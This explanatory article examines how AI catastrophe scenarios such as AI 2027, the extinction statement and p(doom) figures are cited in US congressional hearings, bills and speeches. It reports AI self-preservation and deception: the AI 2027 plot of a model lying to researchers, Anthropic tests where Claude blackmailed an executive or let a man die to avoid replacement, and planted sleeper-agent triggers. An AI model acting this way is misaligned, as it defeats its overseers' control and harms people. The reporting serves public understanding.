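# AI scenarios in legislative hearings and political speeches

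## What does it mean for an official to cite an AI scenario?

An AI scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop and what might follow. Its writers present it as possible, but not necessarily likely. Since 2023, legislators, ministers and security officials have brought scenarios into hearings, speeches and bills, mostly in the United States and Britain, but also in the EU, at the UN and in China. An official can cite a scenario by quoting or paraphrasing it, asking a witness about it, playing a film clip or writing its contents into a bill, with or without naming the source. Even a reference lasting a few seconds may introduce many of the scenario's linked assumptions into law-making, or it may omit nearly all of them.

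### A storyline, a sentence and a number

Much of what officials repeat about AI catastrophe comes from a detailed story, a one-line warning or a bare probability. The story is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, a race to build AI far beyond human ability, and the group calls it their best guess at what the coming years might look like.

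The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company some months ahead of its rivals. In early 2027 OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research itself, so that each generation of its systems helps to build the next. China steals one of the models. OpenBrain's systems meanwhile develop goals of their own, and researchers discover that an AI has lied to them about safety research that could have exposed it. The news leaks. Company executives and senior defence officials must choose between continuing and going back to a weaker model, with a Chinese project only a few months behind. The story has an ending for each choice. If OpenBrain continues, the government spreads the AI through the military and the policy staff, and the AI builds up a robot economy and then kills everyone with a bioweapon. If OpenBrain slows down, outside researchers help it to build a system that obeys a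 small committee, which holds power over the fate of humanity and happens to use it fairly well.

The extinction statement is two years older and one sentence long. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. The statement gives no date, mechanism or policy. The organisers kept it short because, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people find it hard to voice the gravest concerns and a succinct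 statement might "open up discussion". Its brevity also made it easy for heads of government to quote.

P(doom) is a person's best guess at the chance that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity. The term had spread beyond the field by December 2023, when Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained it to general readers. Published values vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20% from Hinton, who added that anyone offering such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess".

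People also disagree about what the number measures. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* reports a complaint by the writer Isaac King that some speakers count only human extinction while others include dystopias, some mean only disasters before a date such as 2040, and some leave out deliberate misuse of AI. A senator who hears only "20%" cannot tell whether the speaker means a 20% chance of extinction by 2040 or a 20% chance that people someday lose control of society.

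### Terms that officials use loosely

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Neither term has an agreed threshold. The AI 2027 team reserves "AGI" for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Legislators have set a lower bar than that even for superintelligence. In the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal define it as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across most domains", can work alone for long stretches, and could alter itself to escape human control. Many researchers would call such a system AGI. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), a summary of their bill, also include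 any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Loss of control ordinarily means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. Here too the legal wording is wider. Hawley and Blumenthal list seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". These include subverting a shutdown mechanism, but also behaving contrary to an operator's instructions. Read literally, the latter would include a chatbot ignoring a request for a short answer.

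### Scenario, forecast and warning

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event, so people can later check whether it was right. A warning is meant to get somebody to act, and may contain little about the future beyond the possibility of harm. A scenario describes how one event could lead to another. The extinction statement is a warning. A p(doom) has the form of a forecast, but nobody can score it until the speaker defines the event.

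AI 2027 is harder to classify because it calls itself "one of many possible futures" but also states that its goal is "predictive accuracy". A scenario that detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, even if each step is likely. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11% (0.8^10).

Kokotajlo and colleagues defend the exercise by comparing it to the American military, which runs war games over Taiwan without assuming that a real war would go the same way. Players learn which decisions come early and which of their assumptions conflict. The AI 2027 team ran about 25 tabletop exercises itself. Forecasters can also compare a detailed scenario with later events and adjust their forecasts. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) did this and found that AI was advancing at roughly 70 to 90% of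 the scenario's pace. The group also conceded that the scenario appeared to have missed on China, whose leaders pull the country's AI research together under state direction in mid-2026 in the story, because it saw no sign that they had done so.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* caused trouble. In November 2025 the writers added a note that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2026 a 10% chance and 2027 a 20% chance, and spreads the other 70% thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI will probably come after it. Few readers remember this distinction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, describes the anger of Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, when one of the writers moved to later dates. Marcus had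 called the scenario "a work of fiction" from the start. Krishnan's complaint is partly fair, since writers who put a year in the title and aim at accuracy can expect people to hold them to it.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the new scenario, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the writers want a "verified slowdown" in reality too. An official who commends *AI 2040* is therefore backing a plan, unlike one who only mentions *AI 2027*.

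### Futures without a catastrophe

Hopeful accounts of AI are scenarios too, although officials seldom call them that. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #117*, Vice President JD Vance recalled predictions from the 1970s that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work. Vance said that there are more tellers now, and that truck drivers may likewise end up with more sleep and higher wages. His account has a mechanism and an outcome, and it is as open to challenge as a story about robots. A legislator who calls AI a passing fashion is also relying on a scenario, one in which progress stalls, the data centers never earn back their cost, and the promised cures do not arrive.

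In American politics, the most common alternative to the catastrophe scenario is defeat by China. Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Fear of losing the race gives a government a reason to speed up AI development, whereas fear of losing control gives it a reason to slow down. When Douthat asked whether Washington could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know. He added that China might not pause, and that Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

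### Forms of citation

The forms differ mainly in how easily a listener can trace them back to a source.

- Quotation: Senator Bernie Sanders put Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance" of AI wiping out humanity into the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).
- Loose reference: Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." The guest was Kokotajlo and the paper AI 2027, but Vance gave neither name.
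- Question to a witness: Representative Neal Dunn asked at a House hearing about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, according to Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.
- Film: at the same hearing Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described it as the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army".
- Wording of a bill: Hawley and Blumenthal made "loss-of-control scenario" a defined legal term.

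Krishnamoorthi's use of the clip also shows how a citation can merge separate scenarios. According to the transcript of the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he went straight from the machines' revolt to a warning that China is making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". But an AI army that had escaped human control would not take orders from Beijing. A witness, Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, then distinguished the two scenarios for the committee, describing one as a contest with China for economic and military advantage and the other as a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time".

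### Where citations happen

In a US congressional hearing, the committee's chair largely decides the subject and the witnesses. The minority party can usually name a witness by informal agreement. It also has a formal right to call its own witnesses on an additional day, but the Congressional Research Service (2013), which advises Congress, notes that the committee can keep them to the announced subject. The chair's choice of witnesses therefore strongly affects what is discussed. The June 2025 hearing was about competition with China, and superintelligence entered its record largely because Beall was on the panel.

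Witnesses normally submit written statements in advance, which committee and personal staff use to draft questions. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* says that House rules guarantee each member five minutes with each witness, but the Rules Committee's guide *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process* adds that in practice the five minutes usually cover the whole panel. Answers count against that time, so a member can fit in one vivid reference and a follow-up but can hardly go through the steps of a long scenario. A question also doesn't prove that the member has read anything. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda telling Beall that "your testimony makes clear" that superintelligence is among the largest existential threats, a line an aide could have written from Beall's statement.

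A closed forum doesn't have the time limits of a hearing and usually leaves no transcript. Senator Chuck Schumer held a series of them on AI in the autumn of 2023, where senators questioned executives, researchers and campaigners in private. Outsiders know about those sessions from the written statements and from what participants chose to repeat. In a floor speech, a member of Congress speaks without a witness or an opponent who must reply, and the words go into the *Congressional Record*. Speechwriters and departments work on a prime minister's speech before it is delivered, so a scenario in the final text has some standing as government policy, whatever the prime minister privately thinks of it.

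The legal effect of a scenario cited in a bill depends on where it appears. Findings and "sense of Congress" provisions state opinions and bind nobody. Sanders's bill quotes Hinton in its findings, so the section that would halt data center construction would have the same effect without the quotation. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill includes a loss-of-control scenario in its binding provisions. It would require the Department of Energy to collect data on how likely each advanced AI system is to cause such a scenario, and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for not taking part in the testing program.

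### Three explanations

Officials may cite a scenario because they think its events are likely enough to act on, or because it supports a measure they already wanted for other reasons. They may also cite it to show an audience where they stand, whether or not they think the events are likely.

One citation can fit all three. Sanders's data center findings list Hinton's number alongside predictions of mass job losses and the electricity use of a site in Louisiana, and a senator worried about any one of these could have written the same moratorium. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) observed that the ban on superintelligence Sanders announced in September 2026, even if it failed, showed that he believed there was an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

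## When do officials start talking about AI catastrophe, and when do they stop?

Officials talked about AI catastrophe often in 2023 and much less in the winter of 2024–25. They returned to it during 2025. In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for action within days of a researcher resigning from Anthropic with a public warning. Officials mostly talked about catastrophe more after a warning or an alarming AI system, and when they talked about it less, the reasons had more to do with elections, recesses and newer controversies than with evidence that the danger had shrunk.

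### From the extinction statement to Paris

Several events in 2023 caused the first rise. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, the extinction statement appeared in May, and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held an international AI safety summit in November. In Washington, Schumer organised three briefings for all senators and nine closed forums, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Interest lasted into 2024. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, on the warnings from Hinton and others: "I don't think we can afford to ignore that". In the same year, Schumer and three other senators asked congressional committees to define AGI and to work out how likely it was and how large its risks would be.

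The philosophy paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) says concern about existential risk plays "an increasing role" in policy debates. But its latest legislative example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. On returning to office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government.

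Vance's speech in Paris the following month is the clearest statement of the new mood. He said he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety", which he noted had been the conference's title a couple of years before, but to talk about "AI opportunity". In a much-quoted line, he said the future would be won by building things such as power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing". He allowed that some safety concerns would remain, but advised governments to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety regulation, since the rules may mainly benefit that company. He turned attention away from loss of control without arguing that it was unlikely, and gave his listeners a reason to distrust people who kept raising it.

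The quiet ended three months later, when Vance told Douthat that he had read AI 2027. In June 2025 the House committee on competition with China heard Beall testify about superintelligence. Representative Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, according to Transformer. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill that autumn. In 2026 a developer judged its new model too dangerous to release to the public. Raw Story describes this as a jolt to a Congress that mostly knew little about AI. By late summer, LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that recent cyber incidents had made legislators in both parties worry about developers losing control of their models.

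When the subject came back, it was more partisan. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, a reporter built a database of members' statements and bills and found that Democrats generally wanted more guardrails, while Republicans mostly wanted a hands-off approach. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told the reporter that much of the bipartisanship had "ground to a halt" within his three years in Congress.

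### Counting the words

This timeline relies on events and quotations because there is no good count of how often "superintelligence", "AGI" or "extinction" came up between 2023 and 2026 in the *Congressional Record*, hearing transcripts or Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. A simple word search would be misleading, since "AGI" means adjusted gross income in American tax debates and legislators who mention extinction are usually talking about animals. A useful count would require reading the passages, or at least a sample of them, and dividing the number of relevant ones by the number of days the chamber sat.

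Counts of the word "superintelligence" have become even harder to interpret since September 2026. That month Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in official documents where the law permits. The government's centre for AI standards now has the phrase in its name, so any witness who mentions the centre would add to the count. Few politicians have adopted the term. EconoTimes' *Republican Politicians Mostly Keep Using “AI” Despite Trump’s Push* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* analysis that found it in one of every 12 posts in a recent sample from Republican politicians. Even so, a researcher who found the term rising in late 2026 would have to read each use to tell whether the speaker was alarmed or following the order.

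Two people have measured attention to AI in Congress by counting members rather than words. For *What Washington says about AGI*, Roe (2026) had one AI model search the web for every member's public statements on AI and a second model score them. About 20 members, under 4% of Congress, were scored as taking AGI seriously. A third of them talked only or mainly about beating China, so the number worried about catastrophe was smaller. The search found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members. Roe calls the scores noisy and says he spot-checked only some of them.

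Ten months later, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 members of the House who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously, about 30% of the seats in the Congress that meets in January 2027 (*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*). An AI model assigned the initial grades. Amram then checked nearly all the senators himself but was less thorough with the House.

The two figures do not establish an eightfold rise, because Roe scored belief in AGI and Amram scored concern about catastrophe, with different instructions and partly different politicians. There was very probably still a large increase, since changes of method are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 140 people. Neither count can show a fall, because both record whether a member has ever said something, and a member who spoke once and then dropped the subject still counts. Roe's list includes Representative Dan Crenshaw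 on the basis of a 2023 podcast.

### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had been at the company for four months and gave up his equity by leaving. He had worked there, and previously at OpenAI, on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that his post had more than 100 million views within days.

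Anthropic staff then publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026: *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade" (BNN Bloomberg, 2026: *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*). His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

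The three men were talking about different periods. The end of the decade was little more than three years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. Someone reading the posts together could easily apply Hubinger's 10% to Coxon's deadline, though neither man had done so.

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action that week. They wanted quite different things.

- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI.
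- Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.
- Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, published a five-step plan that included certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.
- Representative Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, promoted his existing "kill switch" bill, and Sanders and Casar promised their ban on superintelligence.
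- Representative Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the kill-switch bill with Lieu, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking.

The proposal with the best prospects predated Coxon's warning. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, were already drafting a safety bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that AI companies and campaign groups had begun commenting on the text. The News International credited Coxon's post with bringing the three senators together, but by Gold's account it can at most have sped up their work. Cruz described the bill as dealing with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", a scenario in which people misuse AI to build weapons. Coxon had warned of a different danger, which such a law might do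 little to address.

House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a vote on a narrow bill about data centers and announced nothing broader. Trump said on 10 September that he had no such concerns, and Hallas (2026) reported in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that Trump had largely dismissed them as fearmongering.

The House had hardly any time left in any case. It was in recess when Coxon posted, and was due back for four days the following week before leaving for six weeks, until the midterm elections on 3 November. Luna's special session would have provided more time, but it needed Johnson's support. Several Democrats were already describing AI as work for 2027. Representative Joe Morelle of New York called it a top priority "in the next Congress", but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argued for acting before members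 left.

On 15 September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing the leadership for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Senate had three AI bills and no timetable for voting on them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). A day later, and eight days after Coxon's post, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged the window for action before the elections "essentially shut". Congress then adjourned without passing any AI law, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* (2026). By the end of the month, the talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had also stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

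The elections ended the session but kept AI catastrophe under discussion outside it. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said on 23 September, as quoted in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). Coxon was due to appear before the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026). Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to testify while the council considered its own package of bills. Later, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, which Law360 described in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

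### The select committee

A chamber sets up a select committee to deal with a particular subject, usually for a limited time. Gallego's idea attracted support partly because it committed nobody to a view of the danger, so supporting it is poor evidence that a member is alarmed. One senior Democrat, who privately thought Coxon was wrong, favoured the committee because it could learn about AI "for me" and save staff time. Lieu had also privately suggested such a committee to the House Democratic leadership. Some members objected that it would take business from existing committees, but most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support and a decent chance.

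The decision in the House was largely up to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. He was undecided on 11 September. Two days later he said on television that legislators needed to "act urgently", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). That same month an AI program built by one of his staff, which read other Democrats' posts and drafted lines for him, recommended hearings "rather than a bill" and advised him to avoid echoing Coxon's concerns, because Anthropic had given money to Democrats. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) recounts this from a report in the *Washington Sun* and adds that, according to Jeffries' office, he did not know about the program and never used its material. The program's advice shows how easily a warning about extinction becomes a question of party positioning, but it is not evidence of what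 Jeffries thought.

The Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposed a panel drawn from both chambers to deal with the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. But a different AI story was taking up the incoming majority's time. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reinstated Jensen Huang as its chief executive on 23 November amid questions about its compliance with export controls. The newest entries at that point in Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of planned investigations, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), all concerned Nvidia. On 3 December, Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries announced a task force on corruption and litigation (*SPEAKER-DESIGNATE JEFFRIES STATEMENT ANNOUNCING HOUSE DEMOCRATIC TASK FORCE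 ON CORRUPTION*, 2026). The AI committee was still a proposal, and none of the September bills had become law.

### New evidence or a new speaker?

Solender mentions no experiment, leaked document or unreleased model in describing the posts. The researchers reported what they and their colleagues believed, and most of that was already public. Anthropic's chief executive had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and his published estimate of 10 to 25% is compatible with Hubinger's. Hinton and Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024, had already given warnings from inside the industry.

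A new speaker can still provide some evidence. Legislators who had taken Vance's advice could dismiss an executive's warning as a bid for favourable regulation or a boast about the product. Those explanations are less plausible for a man who gives up his equity, or for employees who contradict their company's interest under their own names. It was Hubinger's job to have a plan, and he admitted there was none. All this should make a legislator more confident that the researchers meant what they wrote, but the posts added very little on whether they are right about AI.

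A resignation alone is not enough to get Congress talking. When Leike resigned, he publicly complained that OpenAI was neglecting safety, but there was no rush of proposals like the one that followed Coxon's resignation. Coxon used plainer words and had colleagues who backed him. He also spoke after months of incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside systems, when a bill was already in draft and an election was eight weeks away. Any of these could have made the difference, and one episode is not enough to tell which did. The most likely explanation is that the incidents had made legislators receptive and the resignation gave them an occasion to speak. Amram hopes another "Coxon-level media event" would help get a law through Congress in 2027. The first one led to dozens of statements in a week, but Congress had still not passed a law three months later.

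## What happens to AI scenarios in US congressional hearings?

Members of Congress often quote an AI scenario accurately and then ask the witness about something else. Transcripts are the best place to see this because they include the quotation, the question that follows and the witness's reply.

### Altman's warning becomes a question about jobs

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement appeared, Blumenthal chaired a Senate hearing on AI at which the most prominent witness was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Blumenthal opened by playing an AI imitation of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. He himself said that perhaps "the biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would put huge numbers of people out of work.

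Blumenthal came back to this when he questioned Altman. In the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), he quotes Altman's view that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then says, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and asks what Altman's biggest nightmare is and whether Altman shares his concern.

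Blumenthal quoted accurately from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post that Altman published in 2015, before OpenAI existed. The post is about human extinction and doesn't mention employment. Altman argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would not need to be malicious to kill them. Most goals are easier to reach with resources that people are using, so the machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. He compared this to washing one's hands, which kills bacteria but isn't done out of ill will towards them. He also wrote that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted, and that software able to improve itself might seem slow for years and then get out of control very quickly.

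Altman did not correct the senator. He answered that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that it was good at tasks but not at whole jobs, and that the jobs of the future would be better. IBM's Christina Montgomery replied next, and she also talked about jobs and described her company's training courses. Marcus, the third witness, objected. He did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and he pointed out that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Marcus raised this even though he had just suggested that AGI might be 50 years away.

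Blumenthal let Altman respond, and Altman said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He did not say what would go wrong or who would be hurt. Blumenthal thanked him and gave the floor to Hawley. Senator Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, later referred to the answer but repeated only that things could go quite wrong. Capelouto (2023), reporting the hearing for Semafor that day, led with Altman's prediction that GPT-4 would "entirely automate away some jobs".

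Blumenthal probably didn't mean to mislead anyone. He said "may" and asked an open question. He had already named job losses as his own nightmare, and he seems to have read that worry into Altman's sentence. Altman had less excuse, because he was under oath and knew what he had written. Two weeks later he signed a statement about extinction. He may have found jobs a more comfortable subject in front of the cameras, or he may have answered the last thing he heard. Either way, the senators missed a chance to ask Altman how a machine could wipe out humanity, which he had already described.

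The policy proposals showed the same mismatch. Altman proposed that the government license and test AI models above a certain level of capability. This is a sensible response to the danger in his blog post, but a strange response to office workers losing their jobs. Blumenthal asked about independent testing laboratories and "nutrition labels" that would tell consumers how much to trust a chatbot.

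One garbled question is weak evidence of a senator's later views. Sen. Richard Blumenthal opened the next hearing in the series by saying that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy", according to his office. At that hearing, he also suggested that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

### Six hearings and one coder

The subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. They covered general rules for AI, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of people who had worked inside AI companies. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings, which had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach listed the witnesses by affiliation, then used thematic analysis, which involved marking passages of one to six lines, grouping them into themes and writing memos on which shared understandings of AI kept coming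 up.

Leach found three recurring narratives, none of them about catastrophe. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said AI tools might one day help cure cancer, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the cash value of AGI at no less than $14 quadrillion. Leach argues that such large promises make any present harm seem worth bearing. The second narrative is that AI is inevitable. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach calls the third narrative "AI nationalism": American companies build American values into their systems, China builds in its own, and heavy regulation would be un-American. Witnesses used it to argue for light regulation of particular uses of AI rather than of the technology itself.

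Leach's most interesting observations are about how senators repeat what they have heard. Altman told the first hearing that current systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat. The same kind of omission occurred with the extinction warning, but here it made AI sound better.

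Some of Leach's other examples are weaker. Leach cites Durbin as a senator who adopted the industry's optimism, but according to the transcript, Durbin spoke before any witness testified. He said that drug companies "could" use AI to find treatments, then immediately called the danger "profound, as well", which Leach does not quote. Senator Cory Booker also cannot have picked up the genie metaphor from Dally, because Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third.

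Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 people. Ten is the right number only if it includes Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom the appendix places in both academia and the technology industry. Marcus spent much of his opening statement attacking the companies, whose preferred plan, he said, "boils down to 'Trust us'". Without those two, eight of the 21 came purely from industry, a large minority.

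A thematic analysis by one person can show that a narrative was present, how speakers expressed it and what they used it for. Readers can check the quotations against the transcripts and disagree. But Leach gives representative examples instead of counts, so the study can't show how common each narrative was. It also can't show that testimony changed a senator's mind. Leach was looking for the influence of industry, and a coder looking for fear might have found a fourth theme in the same 15 hours.

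A second coder might also have read the inevitability passages differently. Leach concludes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI down. But Altman had asked for licences, and Blumenthal complained that companies were in a gold rush with "no rules" and few law enforcers. This complaint suggests that Blumenthal wanted some rules, and he later wrote the loss-of-control bill with Hawley.

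### A film clip, a bunker and a blackmail test

The House Select Committee on China announced in *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) that the June 2025 hearing, where Krishnamoorthi played his film clip, would examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the most "AGI-serious" discussion in the history of Congress. Mowshowitz agreed that some questions were excellent but thought most of the talk was rhetoric about winning.

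Krishnamoorthi presented a clip as coming from *The Matrix*, but according to Mowshowitz it did not. Nobody asked a witness about the clip, so nobody had to say whether a machine uprising was likely or how one might start. Krishnamoorthi used it to lead into his announcement of an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to obey the laws that apply to people. He had just described another bill, unrelated to the clip, that would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models.

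He also showed a poster about a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to "build a bunker before we release AGI". A few minutes later, in his opening statement, Beall credited Krishnamoorthi with mentioning the bunkers and said that the architects of these systems "are purchasing" them. This time the witness had changed the story, turning one man's reported wish into purchases by several people.

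The blackmail test was better supported. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, described it in his opening statement to the House Select Committee on China, according to the hearing transcript. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional firm and had given it access to emails. These implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark added that models from every major AI company did similar things in tests, that the situation was extreme and that nobody had yet seen such behaviour in the real world.

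Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the test in Clark's newsletter. He was unsure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude, but he got the main facts right and stressed that it was an experiment. He also noticed that the model had made no apparent effort to check the damaging information before using it, a detail Clark had left out. He then said that his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data, and asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?"

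Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it. He said the severe risks could come from Chinese models, which outsiders cannot examine in the same way. Dunn replied that he was "not sure I feel a lot better". Mowshowitz objected that Clark's answer does not explain why people needn't worry, and he has a point, because publishing a result tells people about a danger but does not reduce it.

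Dunn asked whether a Chinese AI could go into a "sleeper mode" and behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said yes, and described Anthropic's demonstration that somebody can plant hidden behaviour in a model, which then stays harmless until a trigger word or phrase appears. Dunn seemed to be picturing something different, a machine that waits for the right moment to change its behaviour. Screening foreign models might help against planted behaviour, but it would do nothing about an American model that had learned by itself to wait.

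Krishnamoorthi asked about a later Anthropic experiment, in which an AI called Alex learned that a man called Kyle wanted to replace it. Krishnamoorthi said that Alex, given the opportunity to let Kyle die, "chose to save itself and, essentially, kill the human". Clark answered that these were edge cases and that models "sometimes" take such actions. "So the answer is yes," said Krishnamoorthi, and Clark agreed. Neither he nor Dunn asked how often the models did these things. Even one case in a thousand trials would be alarming, but lawmakers would need a different law if it happened in most trials.

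Clark used the blackmail test to argue for more federal testing of AI models and for export controls on advanced chips, because Americans "can't manage this in China". He used it best in reply to Moran, who had asked about AI systems that carry out their own research. Clark said that nobody would want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its successor. A rare fault that is only a nuisance in an office assistant could be passed on to every later model if it occurs in a system that builds its successors. Clark then said that neglecting such safety problems would mean losing the race.

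Moran also asked what red line America could not allow China to cross. Beall placed it at the point where an AGI-level system could build its own successors, and he did not limit this to Chinese systems. Moran said he absolutely agreed, and finished by saying that America had to win the race, which would mean crossing that line first if Beall is right.

Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked the most careful question of the day, which was whether any country's loss of control, including America's, could create an independent AI "actor" that the whole world would have to deal with. Krishnamoorthi's clip had fitted easily into an opening statement, but Tokuda had spent most of her five minutes on budget cuts and infrastructure, so she had to request her answer in writing.

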